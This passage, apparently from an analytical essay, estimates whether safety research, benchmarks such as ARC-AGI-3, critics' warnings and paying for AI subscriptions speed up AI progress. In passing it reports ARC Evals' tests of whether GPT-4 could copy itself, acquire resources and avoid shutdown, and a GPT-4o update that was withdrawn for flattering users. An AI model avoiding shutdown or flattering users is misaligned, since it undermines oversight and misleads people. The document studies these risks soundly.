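Studies of algorithmic progress can't settle this dispute because they measure how efficiently a model learns, while RLHF mainly makes a model more useful to customers. Byrnes lists RLHF among the changes that nobody can express as a gain in efficiency. Its largest effect may have been on investment. Suppose, with invented figures, that RLHF brought the ChatGPT boom forward by six months, and that the boom raised research spending by half. If progress speeds up in proportion to spending, the field gained about three months. But the field gained almost nothing if imitation learning would have produced a similar product at almost the same time. The estimate therefore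 depends more on Christiano's claim about imitation learning than on the general point that there are few safety researchers.

Christiano also thought that avoiding RLHF would have had a downside, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caused a more abrupt change when they realised their mistake. Conjecture's researchers answered that bringing out a model's hidden abilities is the same as advancing capabilities. They wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone did so for the sake of safety, because such work brings money and prestige and any one group can go ahead without the others' consent.

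Research on how models work can also help people design new ones. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The designers of H3, an alternative to the transformer, used simple tests of this ability to find out what their network lacked, and the designers of Hyena, a later alternative, used similar tests. The work on induction heads clearly helped capabilities research, but there is little sign that it sped up progress at the frontier. In 2025, Amodei still referred to "the basic Transformer architecture that all of today's models use".

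### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Some work that its authors call safety research may be hard to tell apart from capabilities work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to show progress on safety. For a set of language models, they combined each model's scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

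| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
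| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the first five safety benchmarks in the table follow general ability at least as closely as those tests do. A company can improve its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

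They also found that intuition poorly predicted which benchmarks would track capability. For example, models' knowledge of what is ethical correlated with their general ability, but their tendency to behave well did not. Someone choosing a safety project can check in advance whether its benchmark tracks capability, which is more than defenders of the lumping view would expect.

The correlations compare different models, so they don't show that safety papers speed up AI. A method that raises one model's TruthfulQA score might leave its other abilities unchanged. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches reality. It has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, but it may isolate the improvement researchers care about when they use it to compare several methods on the same model. A high correlation is a reason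 to check whether a safety method also adds to general ability, which requires testing the model with and without the method.

### Ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher

A critic of Leake's request to stop publishing ideas about AI argued that it could slow safety research much more than capabilities research. The critic estimated that at least ten times as many people worked on capabilities as on safety, and assumed that both groups were equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities work would speed up by less than 10%, so their safety papers presumably speed it up by much less. In the critic's example, stopping publication would slow safety research by half.

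The 10% figure is fairly robust. It assumes that speed rises in proportion to the number of researchers, which is a *λ* of 1 in the earlier formula. The increase is about 5% with a *λ* of 0.5, and 14% with the doubtful estimate of 1.40.

The assumption that safety papers help capabilities less than full-time capabilities work is more open to question. Another participant gave RLHF as a counterexample because it had turned OpenAI's "weird text predictors" into a generally useful product. The critic doubted that research aimed at safety could do more for capabilities and profit than research aimed directly at them. That doubt is reasonable for the average paper, but one exceptional paper could outweigh hundreds of average ones.

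The 50% figure is an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Suppose secrecy keeps safety research from advancing capabilities at all but slows that research by a fraction *s*, while publishing shortens the time left by a fraction *p*. With *T* years left, safety researchers who keep their work secret complete *T*(1 − *s*) years' worth of work, and those who publish complete *T*(1 − *p*). Publishing is better if *p* is smaller than *s*.

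The next table shows how much safety papers would have to help capabilities before keeping them secret became the better choice. It assumes ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. A value of 1 means a safety researcher's papers help capabilities as much as one more full-time capabilities researcher would.

| Slowdown of safety research from secrecy | Break-even help with *λ* = 1 | Break-even help with *λ* = 0.5 |
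|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If secrecy halves the speed of safety research, the case for publishing is very strong. Secrecy would be better only if safety papers helped capabilities ten times as much as full-time capabilities work does, and even a field full of inventions like RLHF would struggle to reach that level. But if researchers can share results privately and lose only 1% of their speed, secrecy is better once their papers help capabilities a tenth or a fifth as much as full-time capabilities work does.

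The calculation also leaves out uses of extra time other than safety research. Lawmakers need time too, and few would work more slowly if safety researchers published less. If safety research accounted for only half of the value of extra time, secrecy that halved research progress would reduce that value by 25% instead of 50%. Publishing would still be better as long as it shortened timelines by less than a quarter.

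All of this concerns a policy for the whole field, but individual researchers can decide about each paper separately. A researcher who withholds one sensitive result in twenty might avoid most of the help their work would give to capabilities, while losing very little safety progress. So although the critic's arithmetic is a good argument against withholding almost everything, it only weakly supports publishing everything.

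### Safety research, investment and deployment

Safety research might also increase the danger by changing which companies lead or which systems they release. A 2026 forum post argues that when no law requires new safeguards, only cautious companies adopt them, which slows those companies down. Reckless companies then pull ahead, attract more investment and use their stronger models to build the next ones. The author concludes that people should put more effort into policy that requires every company to adopt the same safeguards, but admits that the argument's weakest premise may be that caution slows a company down.

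This argument and the complaint about RLHF apply to different kinds of research. RLHF made products better, so both cautious and reckless companies had a reason to use it. A safeguard that makes a model slower or more expensive does little to advance capabilities, but it gives an advantage to reckless companies that skip it. Researchers who work on such safeguards therefore have less reason to worry about advancing capabilities and more reason to care about regulation.

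An older argument is that fixing an AI system's faults can speed up its deployment. Nobody would buy a robot that cleans houses but occasionally kills a baby, so research that fixes the fault also brings the robot to market. If more powerful systems fail in similar but gradually worse ways, that research makes them safer as well. But if they behave well until they are powerful enough to do something completely different, fixing the visible faults may persuade a company to release a system it should have withheld.

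Companies have good commercial reasons to fix faults that customers can see, so an outsider who helps with these probably changes little. They have much less reason to study dangers that appear only in stronger systems. Outside research on those dangers is more likely to be work that nobody else would have done, but it may also do more harm if it wrongly convinces a company that such a system is safe.

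## Can criticising, testing or warning about AI speed it up?

A critic who finds something an AI system can't do shows its developer what to improve. Tests for dangerous behaviour can give other people ideas for products, and warnings that AI will soon be immensely powerful can attract investors who want that power. Each of these has probably happened at least once, but the effect on the pace of AI progress depends on what the developers, product builders and investors would have done anyway.

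### A test as a target

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released on March 25, 2026. Players, human or AI, see a grid of coloured squares and get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. The best AI model at the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

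The score depends on how few moves a model needs, not only on how many games it wins. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the model used, then squares the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Halving the number of moves can therefore quadruple the score, which makes progress look more sudden than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

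Scores also depend on the harness, the software that controls a model's input and memory. The foundation's standard harness is the same for all models, while its "Provider Adapter" uses memory features that the model's developer designed. The foundation also keeps 110 of the games private, and these are harder than the public ones.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
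| March | Opus 4.6 | Private | Standard | 0.50% |
| June 1 | Opus 4.8 | Private | Standard, reworded prompt | 1.5% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Private | Standard | 30.2% |
| By July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | Standard | 7.8% |
| By July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Private | Standard | 62.7% |
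| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the July 24 score from its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September scores from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large rise in a few weeks. Earlier comparisons are a little less reliable, because ARC Prize reworded its prompt in June and didn't retest six older models.

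François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, had predicted in February that models would master it in about a year, or sooner if large companies targeted it. He had reason to expect that they would, since he had noted when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2024 that OpenAI had trained it on that benchmark's public examples (quoted in Willison, 2024). By 2025, four frontier developers were publishing ARC-AGI scores with their new models, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

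A developer can prepare a model for such a test by having it invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code or mentioned ARC-AGI. The foundation therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

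### Did ARC-AGI-3 make AI better?

There is direct evidence that the foundation's criticism led a developer to act. In the spring, the foundation's staff studied 160 recorded games played by two models. Their report, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, described three ways the models failed. The models learned what one button did without grasping the wider rule, mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, or won a level without understanding why.

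OpenAI writes that this analysis inspired it to examine the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. Its staff found that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the public score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. But OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so this discovery did not make frontier AI more capable. The company learned how to get a better score, and the findings perhaps helped some outside programmers choose better settings.

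Work by outsiders provides a stronger argument that the benchmark sped up AI. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation predicted "significant progress on harness innovation due to ARC-AGI-3" and expected developers to build the most general of these ideas into their models. It cited chain-of-thought prompting as a precedent, since OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason that way.

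Many such ideas don't generalise, though. A Duke University harness designed around three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Its design evidently helped with some games beyond those three, but not all.

Astra's rise may also have been partly specific to this kind of task. TNW found that Astra initially scored no higher than the model it replaced on a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, or Astra may have improved more at exploring and planning than at other things, but the scores don't show which.

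Companies would have wanted those abilities even without ARC-AGI-3, because customers pay for agents that can work with unfamiliar software and remember what they have learned. The benchmark may have led companies to improve them somewhat sooner, but six months of rising scores is not evidence that it sped up AI progress by six months.

ARC Prize lists "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among the goals of its 2026 competition, which offers $2 million in prizes and requires leading entrants to publish their code. The first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 went to a small open model that plays the benchmark's games by writing and running programs. ARC Prize says such prizes exist to "inspire people to try new ideas". For anyone worried about how soon AGI will arrive, the competition is open capabilities work as well as criticism.

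The prizes by themselves probably speed up AI very little. The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams. If each team did a month of work as valuable as a frontier researcher's, and would otherwise have contributed nothing to AI, together they brought dangerous AI forward by a little over two days, based on the earlier estimate of 26 minutes per researcher-year. If only a twentieth of the work was that valuable, they brought it forward by less than three hours. A winning idea could matter much more if frontier developers adopted it, as with published papers.

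### A safety test as a suggestion

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a safety group called ARC Evals (now METR, and unrelated to ARC Prize) tested whether the model could survive on its own. Beth Barnes, who led the group, described the danger as a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the tests, her team wrote a small amount of code that let a language model run programs and act more like an agent. OpenAI described the tests in GPT-4's system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks.

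A commenter on Soares's request that people stop advancing capabilities suggested that these tests might have inspired AutoGPT, a free program that lets GPT-4 plan and carry out tasks by itself. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote the program, had said they did when he announced an early version on Twitter on March 16, 2023, two days after GPT-4's release. In the post, reproduced in Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*, he credited another user, @jacksonfall, and "the tests carried out during the #GPT4 Risk assessment".

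Richards gave a longer account the next year, in OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat*. He called AutoGPT the culmination of many projects over a long period, and said it had seemed obvious that AI should be able to do things, not just predict words. His training in game development had taught him techniques for connecting a model's separate "thoughts". The two accounts are compatible, since the tests may have prompted him to start building something he had wanted to build for years.

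The commenter thought the tests had made no more than a few weeks' difference, because others were already building similar tools. Reporting from the time supports this. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Yohei Nakajima built a similar program, BabyAGI, after noticing people use ChatGPT as a business partner. LangChain, a free tool for linking a model's steps together, already existed. Adept AI, one of the companies developing commercial assistants, had raised $415 million.

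AutoGPT did attract a lot of attention. By 2024 people had made 49,000 copies of its code to modify, and Richards said it had inspired a "plethora" of projects. But Know Your Meme traces the surge of interest to an April 2 tweet by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He could have praised BabyAGI instead.

A few weeks' head start for one kind of program also doesn't bring all of AI forward by as much. AutoGPT didn't change GPT-4. If programs like AutoGPT contributed a tenth of the field's progress at the time, and the tests brought that part forward by three weeks, the field as a whole gained about two days. It would keep that gain only if the head start lasted.

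A few months later, Paul Christiano, whose research centre ran ARC Evals, defended this kind of openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He argued that publishing what AI agents can and can't do greatly reduces risk, even if it draws investment to them. He gave two separate reasons: it is valuable for people to understand what AI can do, and better agents might be neutral or even good for safety.

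One critic doubted the second reason because they expected developers to train agents with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, instead of building them from simple steps that people could follow. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so the objection looks stronger now. But the critic still thought sharing information about what models can do was good on the whole, and the first reason is enough to support that.

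### A warning as an advertisement

In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning that AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman gave no details and may have been teasing an opponent, but his claim partly fits what else is known.

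DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg got to know Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI that Yudkowsky helped start. OpenAI's founders were also responding to fears about AI. In a May 2015 email, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

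Some warnings reached people who then built AI, but those people might have done so anyway. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence before he helped found DeepMind. Google and Facebook began hiring deep learning researchers for commercial reasons, after the field's successes in 2012. The warnings may have affected who led the field more than how quickly it advanced.

Even so, the warnings could be the most harmful thing critics have done by accident. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that OpenAI wouldn't have existed without them, and that OpenAI brought dangerous AI forward by a year. The warnings then sped it up by about five weeks in expectation, compared with minutes for someone who takes a course. These numbers are invented, and halving both the probability and the speed-up would reduce the result to about nine days, but the possibility deserves more attention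 than most worries about individual students.

Yudkowsky's case is much weaker evidence about the effect of warnings today. He reached a few ambitious people when hardly anyone with money took AGI seriously. In 2026, investors already know that AI might be powerful.

Developers' own publicity is more likely to attract new money. In the post that *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes, Soares praised DeepMind for toning down its publicity. For example, he thought the company could have promoted AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, much more. But DeepMind's restraint couldn't prevent the boom that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

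A critic's test can also become publicity. Altman and Chollet discussed how to measure intelligence at the launch event for ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Less than six months later, OpenAI used Astra's 99.9% score to support its claim that the age of AGI had begun. ARC Prize replied that a perfect score had never been meant as proof of AGI, but people who saw only the headline wouldn't have known that.

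### What the critic gives away

Yudkowsky's warnings and the foundation's analysis of failed games could speed up AI in very different ways. A warning that contains no technical information can speed up AI only by changing what people want to build or fund, so its effect depends on the audience. Neither a legislator nor an engineer learns how to make agents more capable by hearing that AI companies can't control them, but the engineer might find the field exciting.

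Technical criticism can help a developer even if only one engineer reads it, provided it contains something the developer didn't know. Often it doesn't, because a company can study its own model's failures in far more detail than an outsider can, and customers report many of them for free. The risk is greater when a critic explains how to get much better performance from a model or demonstrates an ability that others thought impossible. The ARC Evals tests did a little of both by connecting GPT-4 to simple code and treating it as a possible agent.

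Critics can often publish a warning without the method behind it. For example, they can tell the public that a model helped with a cyberattack and give the working instructions only to the developer. Benchmark designers can publish scores and keep their test questions private. This secrecy makes it harder for others to check the results, so an independent group should have access to the questions.

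### What criticism has slowed

Criticism can also restrain developers, though so far its effect on products and publicity has been clearer than its effect on research. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The reversal changed a product millions of people used, but there is no reason to think it delayed the next model.

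Scrutiny of Astra's scores limited what OpenAI could claim about the model. The foundation published both results on launch day and declined to call Astra AGI. TNW reports that Fortune then compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five scores had changed after publication. OpenAI said it was considering reversing one of the changes. Investors had better information as a result, but nobody can say whether any of them spent less.

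The failures that testing and monitoring uncovered in 2026 had a more direct effect, because they led OpenAI to pause training twice. If OpenAI accounted for a quarter of frontier progress and the pauses stopped half its work for 25 days, they delayed the frontier by about three days, though the company may have made up some of that time later. On these invented figures, the pauses delayed AI by more than the ARC Evals tests are likely to have sped it up.

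*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a much stronger response, in which every frontier developer pauses certain work whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model. OpenAI's pauses applied only to its own systems, but 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) noted when it called for better tests. Such commitments require a company to act once a model reaches a certain level of danger, so they depend on accurate measurements. If worried people stopped testing models for fear of helping developers, the companies alone would decide when a model had reached that level.

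## Does using or paying for AI tools speed up AI?

A $20-a-month chatbot subscription probably makes dangerous AI arrive less than a second sooner. But these effects add up across millions of subscribers, and a large business customer or a popular app can contribute far more than one person. Users help AI progress when they pay, when their numbers help developers attract investment, when their conversations become training data, and when they build products that bring in other customers.

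### What one subscription adds

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue (roughly what it would earn in a year at its current rate) of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The figure comes from unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. In September, other unnamed sources had put annualised revenue near $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the later reduction partly to different accounting.

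Someone who pays $240 a year supplies 4.8 billionths of $50 billion. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and the whole field speeds up in proportion to OpenAI's revenue. Then

time saved = ($240 ÷ $50 billion) × 5 years ≈ 0.76 seconds.

With revenue of $70 billion, the time saved would be about half a second. Both figures assume the subscriber pays for all five years. A single year's payments would save about 0.15 seconds.

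The 0.76-second estimate is probably still too high, because OpenAI is only part of the field. If it accounts for a quarter of frontier progress, the estimate falls to 0.19 seconds. Customers also pay for less than half of what OpenAI spends. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. If investors would have covered the same loss without this subscriber, the estimate falls to about 0.09 seconds.

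On the highest of these estimates, about 10,000 subscribers speed up AI as much as one ordinary frontier researcher. But OpenAI has about 100 million paying customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If each paid $240 a year and brought dangerous AI forward by 0.76 seconds, the total would be about 2.4 years. The assumptions are far too crude to rely on that number, but people who refuse to pay worry that many tiny contributions add up to a large one.

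### How fees become computing power

Until recently, investors paid for most frontier AI. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, and it spent much more than that on computing power, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In the first half of 2026, its revenue rose to $16.3 billion, and it spent $8.95 billion on computing power.

Those figures come from the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least 66% of the company's computing bill went on training, research and the staff's own use of Claude, and at most 27% on serving paying customers. After the costs of serving customers, marketing and partners' fees, Anthropic had about 66 cents left from each dollar of revenue, which it could spend on research.

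Anthropic and OpenAI have much larger bills ahead. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. That figure is low because Anthropic rents most of its computing power from companies that build the data centres.

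Paying customers also help a developer persuade investors that it can afford such bills. A commenter on a 2024 forum post, *Cancelling GPT subscription*, argued that if everyone used the free version of ChatGPT and nobody paid, investors would become much less enthusiastic because they would no longer expect to recover the cost of training.

Recent events fit that argument. Hindustan Times notes that AI companies often advertise fast-growing annualised revenue to justify heavy spending and high valuations. OpenAI's revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, and the company recently cut its funding round and target valuation. Investors had also become more nervous about AI companies in general, so the revenue shortfall may not have been the main reason for the cuts.

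Anthropic expected to receive $84.6 billion from its share sale and a private placement, or about $1.25 for every dollar of its annualised third-quarter revenue. If investors would have paid proportionally less had that revenue been lower, a subscriber who pays $240 brings in about $300 of investment. The 0.76-second estimate already includes this effect, because it is based on the assumption that all the field's resources rise in proportion to revenue.

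### When a cancellation frees up chips

However, a developer may not need any one customer's money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. The company says it consistently lacks the chips to meet demand for Claude.

The effect of cancelling a subscription is weaker because Anthropic can reuse the computing capacity this frees. If other customers want more of Claude than Anthropic can supply, they can use that capacity. If they don't, Anthropic can give it to researchers, because it uses the same chips for customers and research.

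A cancellation also can't reduce the number of chips Anthropic has next month. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that the company orders computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, and that many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the chips. Lower revenue could lead it to order fewer chips later. But if dangerous AI were only a year away, many cancellations might slightly speed up research by freeing chips that Anthropic had already paid for.

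What customers buy may also affect what developers build. OnlyCFO quotes Anthropic's statement that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Customers who switch to each new model as soon as it comes out give the company a stronger reason to release another than customers who are content with an old or small model.

### Does a free user cost more than they bring in?

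In a discussion under *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT*, a user without a subscription asked whether to stop using the free version. Stopping would save OpenAI some computing power but might also make investors less confident, and the user wanted to know which effect was larger.

OpenAI earns money from free users through advertising, which brings in revenue at a rate of about $3 billion a year. Its 100 million paying customers are 8.5% of its weekly users, so more than a billion people use ChatGPT without paying. Even if all the advertising revenue came from free users, it would be less than $3 a year each. OpenAI loses money directly on the average free user if serving them costs more than about 25 cents a month.

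Anthropic doesn't show adverts in Claude, so its free users bring in no direct revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that they cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. According to a Chinese article about the filing, 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), Anthropic counts this cost as sales and marketing. Free access lets people get into the habit of using Claude, and programmers who like it may persuade their employers to buy it.

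New free users can therefore be valuable to a developer on average, even if some of them lose it money. If 8.5% of new users went on to pay $240 a year, the average new user would bring in about $20 a year. Someone who never pays, never recommends the product and keeps their conversations out of training probably costs the developer more than they bring in, unless adverts cover the difference. They also add to the user count that investors see, but one more user among over a billion is worth almost nothing.

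### Whose conversations become training data?

Paying for a personal account doesn't keep a user's conversations out of training. Under its late 2025 terms, OpenAI could train on conversations from free and paid personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out. Anthropic had just introduced a similar choice for free, Pro and Max users of Claude, with training allowed by default. Both companies excluded business accounts and API access from training by default. These terms can change, but users can check the current setting in their accounts.

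Opting out of training may not cover every conversation. OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on a conversation if the user rated an answer in it, even if the user had opted out.

Developers can learn from conversations what people ask for and where their models fail, and they can use ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning. Training on ratings doesn't always improve the model. After OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, it said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery.

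One person's ordinary conversations with AI speed up its progress very little. If all ChatGPT conversations together made AI progress 5% faster, an invented and probably generous figure, each of the nearly 1.2 billion weekly users would account for about seven thousandths of a second saved over five years. Removing one user's data would matter even less, because thousands of other people ask similar questions.

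Specialists who write training tasks have a much larger effect. Companies such as Surge AI and Mercor pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write difficult problems and rules for marking the answers. A model can attempt the same problem many times during reinforcement learning, so one good task can contribute more to training than thousands of casual chats. The experts also choose problems that current models can't solve, so this is capabilities work even if they know nothing about neural networks.

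If a specialist's year of work contributes a tenth as much as a frontier researcher's, it brings dangerous AI forward by about two and a half minutes, roughly a thousand times as much as a year's subscription does. The estimate should be lower if many equally good experts are available, and higher if the specialist has rare knowledge that a developer needs.

### Companies that buy access

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay based on how much they use Claude. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that these fees brought in $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Subscriptions, including those for teams and companies, brought in the rest.

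Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. The table applies the subscriber's calculation to these customers, using the company's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year.

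| Customer | Payment to Anthropic per year | Time saved over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Individual subscriber | $240 | 0.6 seconds |
| Business customer | $100,000 | 4 minutes |
| Large business customer | $10 million | 6.5 hours |
| Average of the five largest | 5% of revenue | 3 months |

These are upper estimates because they treat Anthropic as the whole field and assume that no waiting customer would take the buyer's place. If Anthropic accounts for a quarter of frontier progress, the largest customers still bring progress forward by about three weeks each, before accounting for customers who would have replaced them. An employee who chooses a company's AI tools can easily affect more money than they would ever spend on their own subscriptions.

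Some buyers also use a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says these customers probably include rival AI developers training on Claude's responses. Such developers may speed up AI much more through the models they train than through the fees they pay.

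### Founders who build on a model

A founder who builds an app on someone else's model brings the model's developer customers it might not have reached. Suppose an app has 10,000 users who each generate $5 a month in fees for Anthropic. That is $600,000 a year, as much as 2,500 individual subscriptions. By the same calculation, the app brings dangerous AI forward by about 23 minutes over five years, compared with a little over two hours for a frontier researcher. If nine in ten of the users would otherwise have chosen a similar app on the same model, the app's figure falls to about two minutes.

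An app's effect on investors may speed up AI more than the fees do. A successful app can convince investors that a whole type of product will make money, as Mowshowitz and Matuschak feared. The first app to make money in a new industry might change their minds about AI, but yet another app for summarising meetings probably won't.

Developers' own products show how an application can affect frontier AI development. Anthropic's coding tool helped its sales overtake OpenAI's in 2026, according to PYMNTS. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI then regained momentum with new models, aggressive price cuts and more work on AI agents. OpenAI would have built agents anyway, but losing business customers gave it a strong reason to hurry. An outside founder could have a similar effect by finding a use for AI that every developer then competes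 to support.

### What QuitGPT asked for

QuitGPT, the largest boycott of an AI product so far, began in early 2026 and was not an attempt to slow down AI. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) says the campaign urged people to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and move to other chatbots. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* says many organisers were angry about political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others objected to the US immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants.

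Attack of the Fanboy reports that the organisers took inspiration from a video by Scott Galloway, a marketing professor. He argued that losing subscribers could hurt OpenAI enough to shake the stock market, and that the threat of a downturn might then influence the president. The sociologist Dana Fisher told reporters that a few cancellations rarely change a company's behaviour, but that enough of them can put it under pressure.

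The ChatGPT boycott grew after OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. Anthropic's talks with the government had broken down over limits on how the military could use its models. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's offices on March 3, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

Estimates of how many people took part vary widely. Organisers claimed 17,000 pledges in February. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) gives more than 1.5 million, and Rohit Bhargava's *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* (2026) gives 2.5 million. None of these figures is a count of cancelled subscriptions, and many participants may have used ChatGPT for free.

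The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) calculates what an even larger boycott would cost OpenAI. If 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying, the company would lose 500,000 subscribers and about $10 million a month. The article puts this at 0.33% of OpenAI's $30 billion revenue target for 2026, but $120 million a year is 0.4%. If the whole field slowed by 0.4% for five years, dangerous AI would arrive about a week later.

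That week depends on people spending less on AI, which QuitGPT didn't ask them to do. Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store during the boycott, so at least some people seem to have moved from one frontier developer to another. Moving a subscription may reward the company a customer trusts more, but it doesn't reduce the total spent on frontier AI, and it may make the race between developers closer.

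OpenAI kept growing after the boycott. Its revenue rose by 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third, and its number of paying customers increased slightly between those quarters. It might have grown faster without the boycott, but nobody has measured the difference. Anthropic overtook it in quarterly revenue soon after the protests, but this is weak evidence that the boycott had a large effect, because Anthropic earns most of its money from business use.

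### Is refusing to pay only symbolic?

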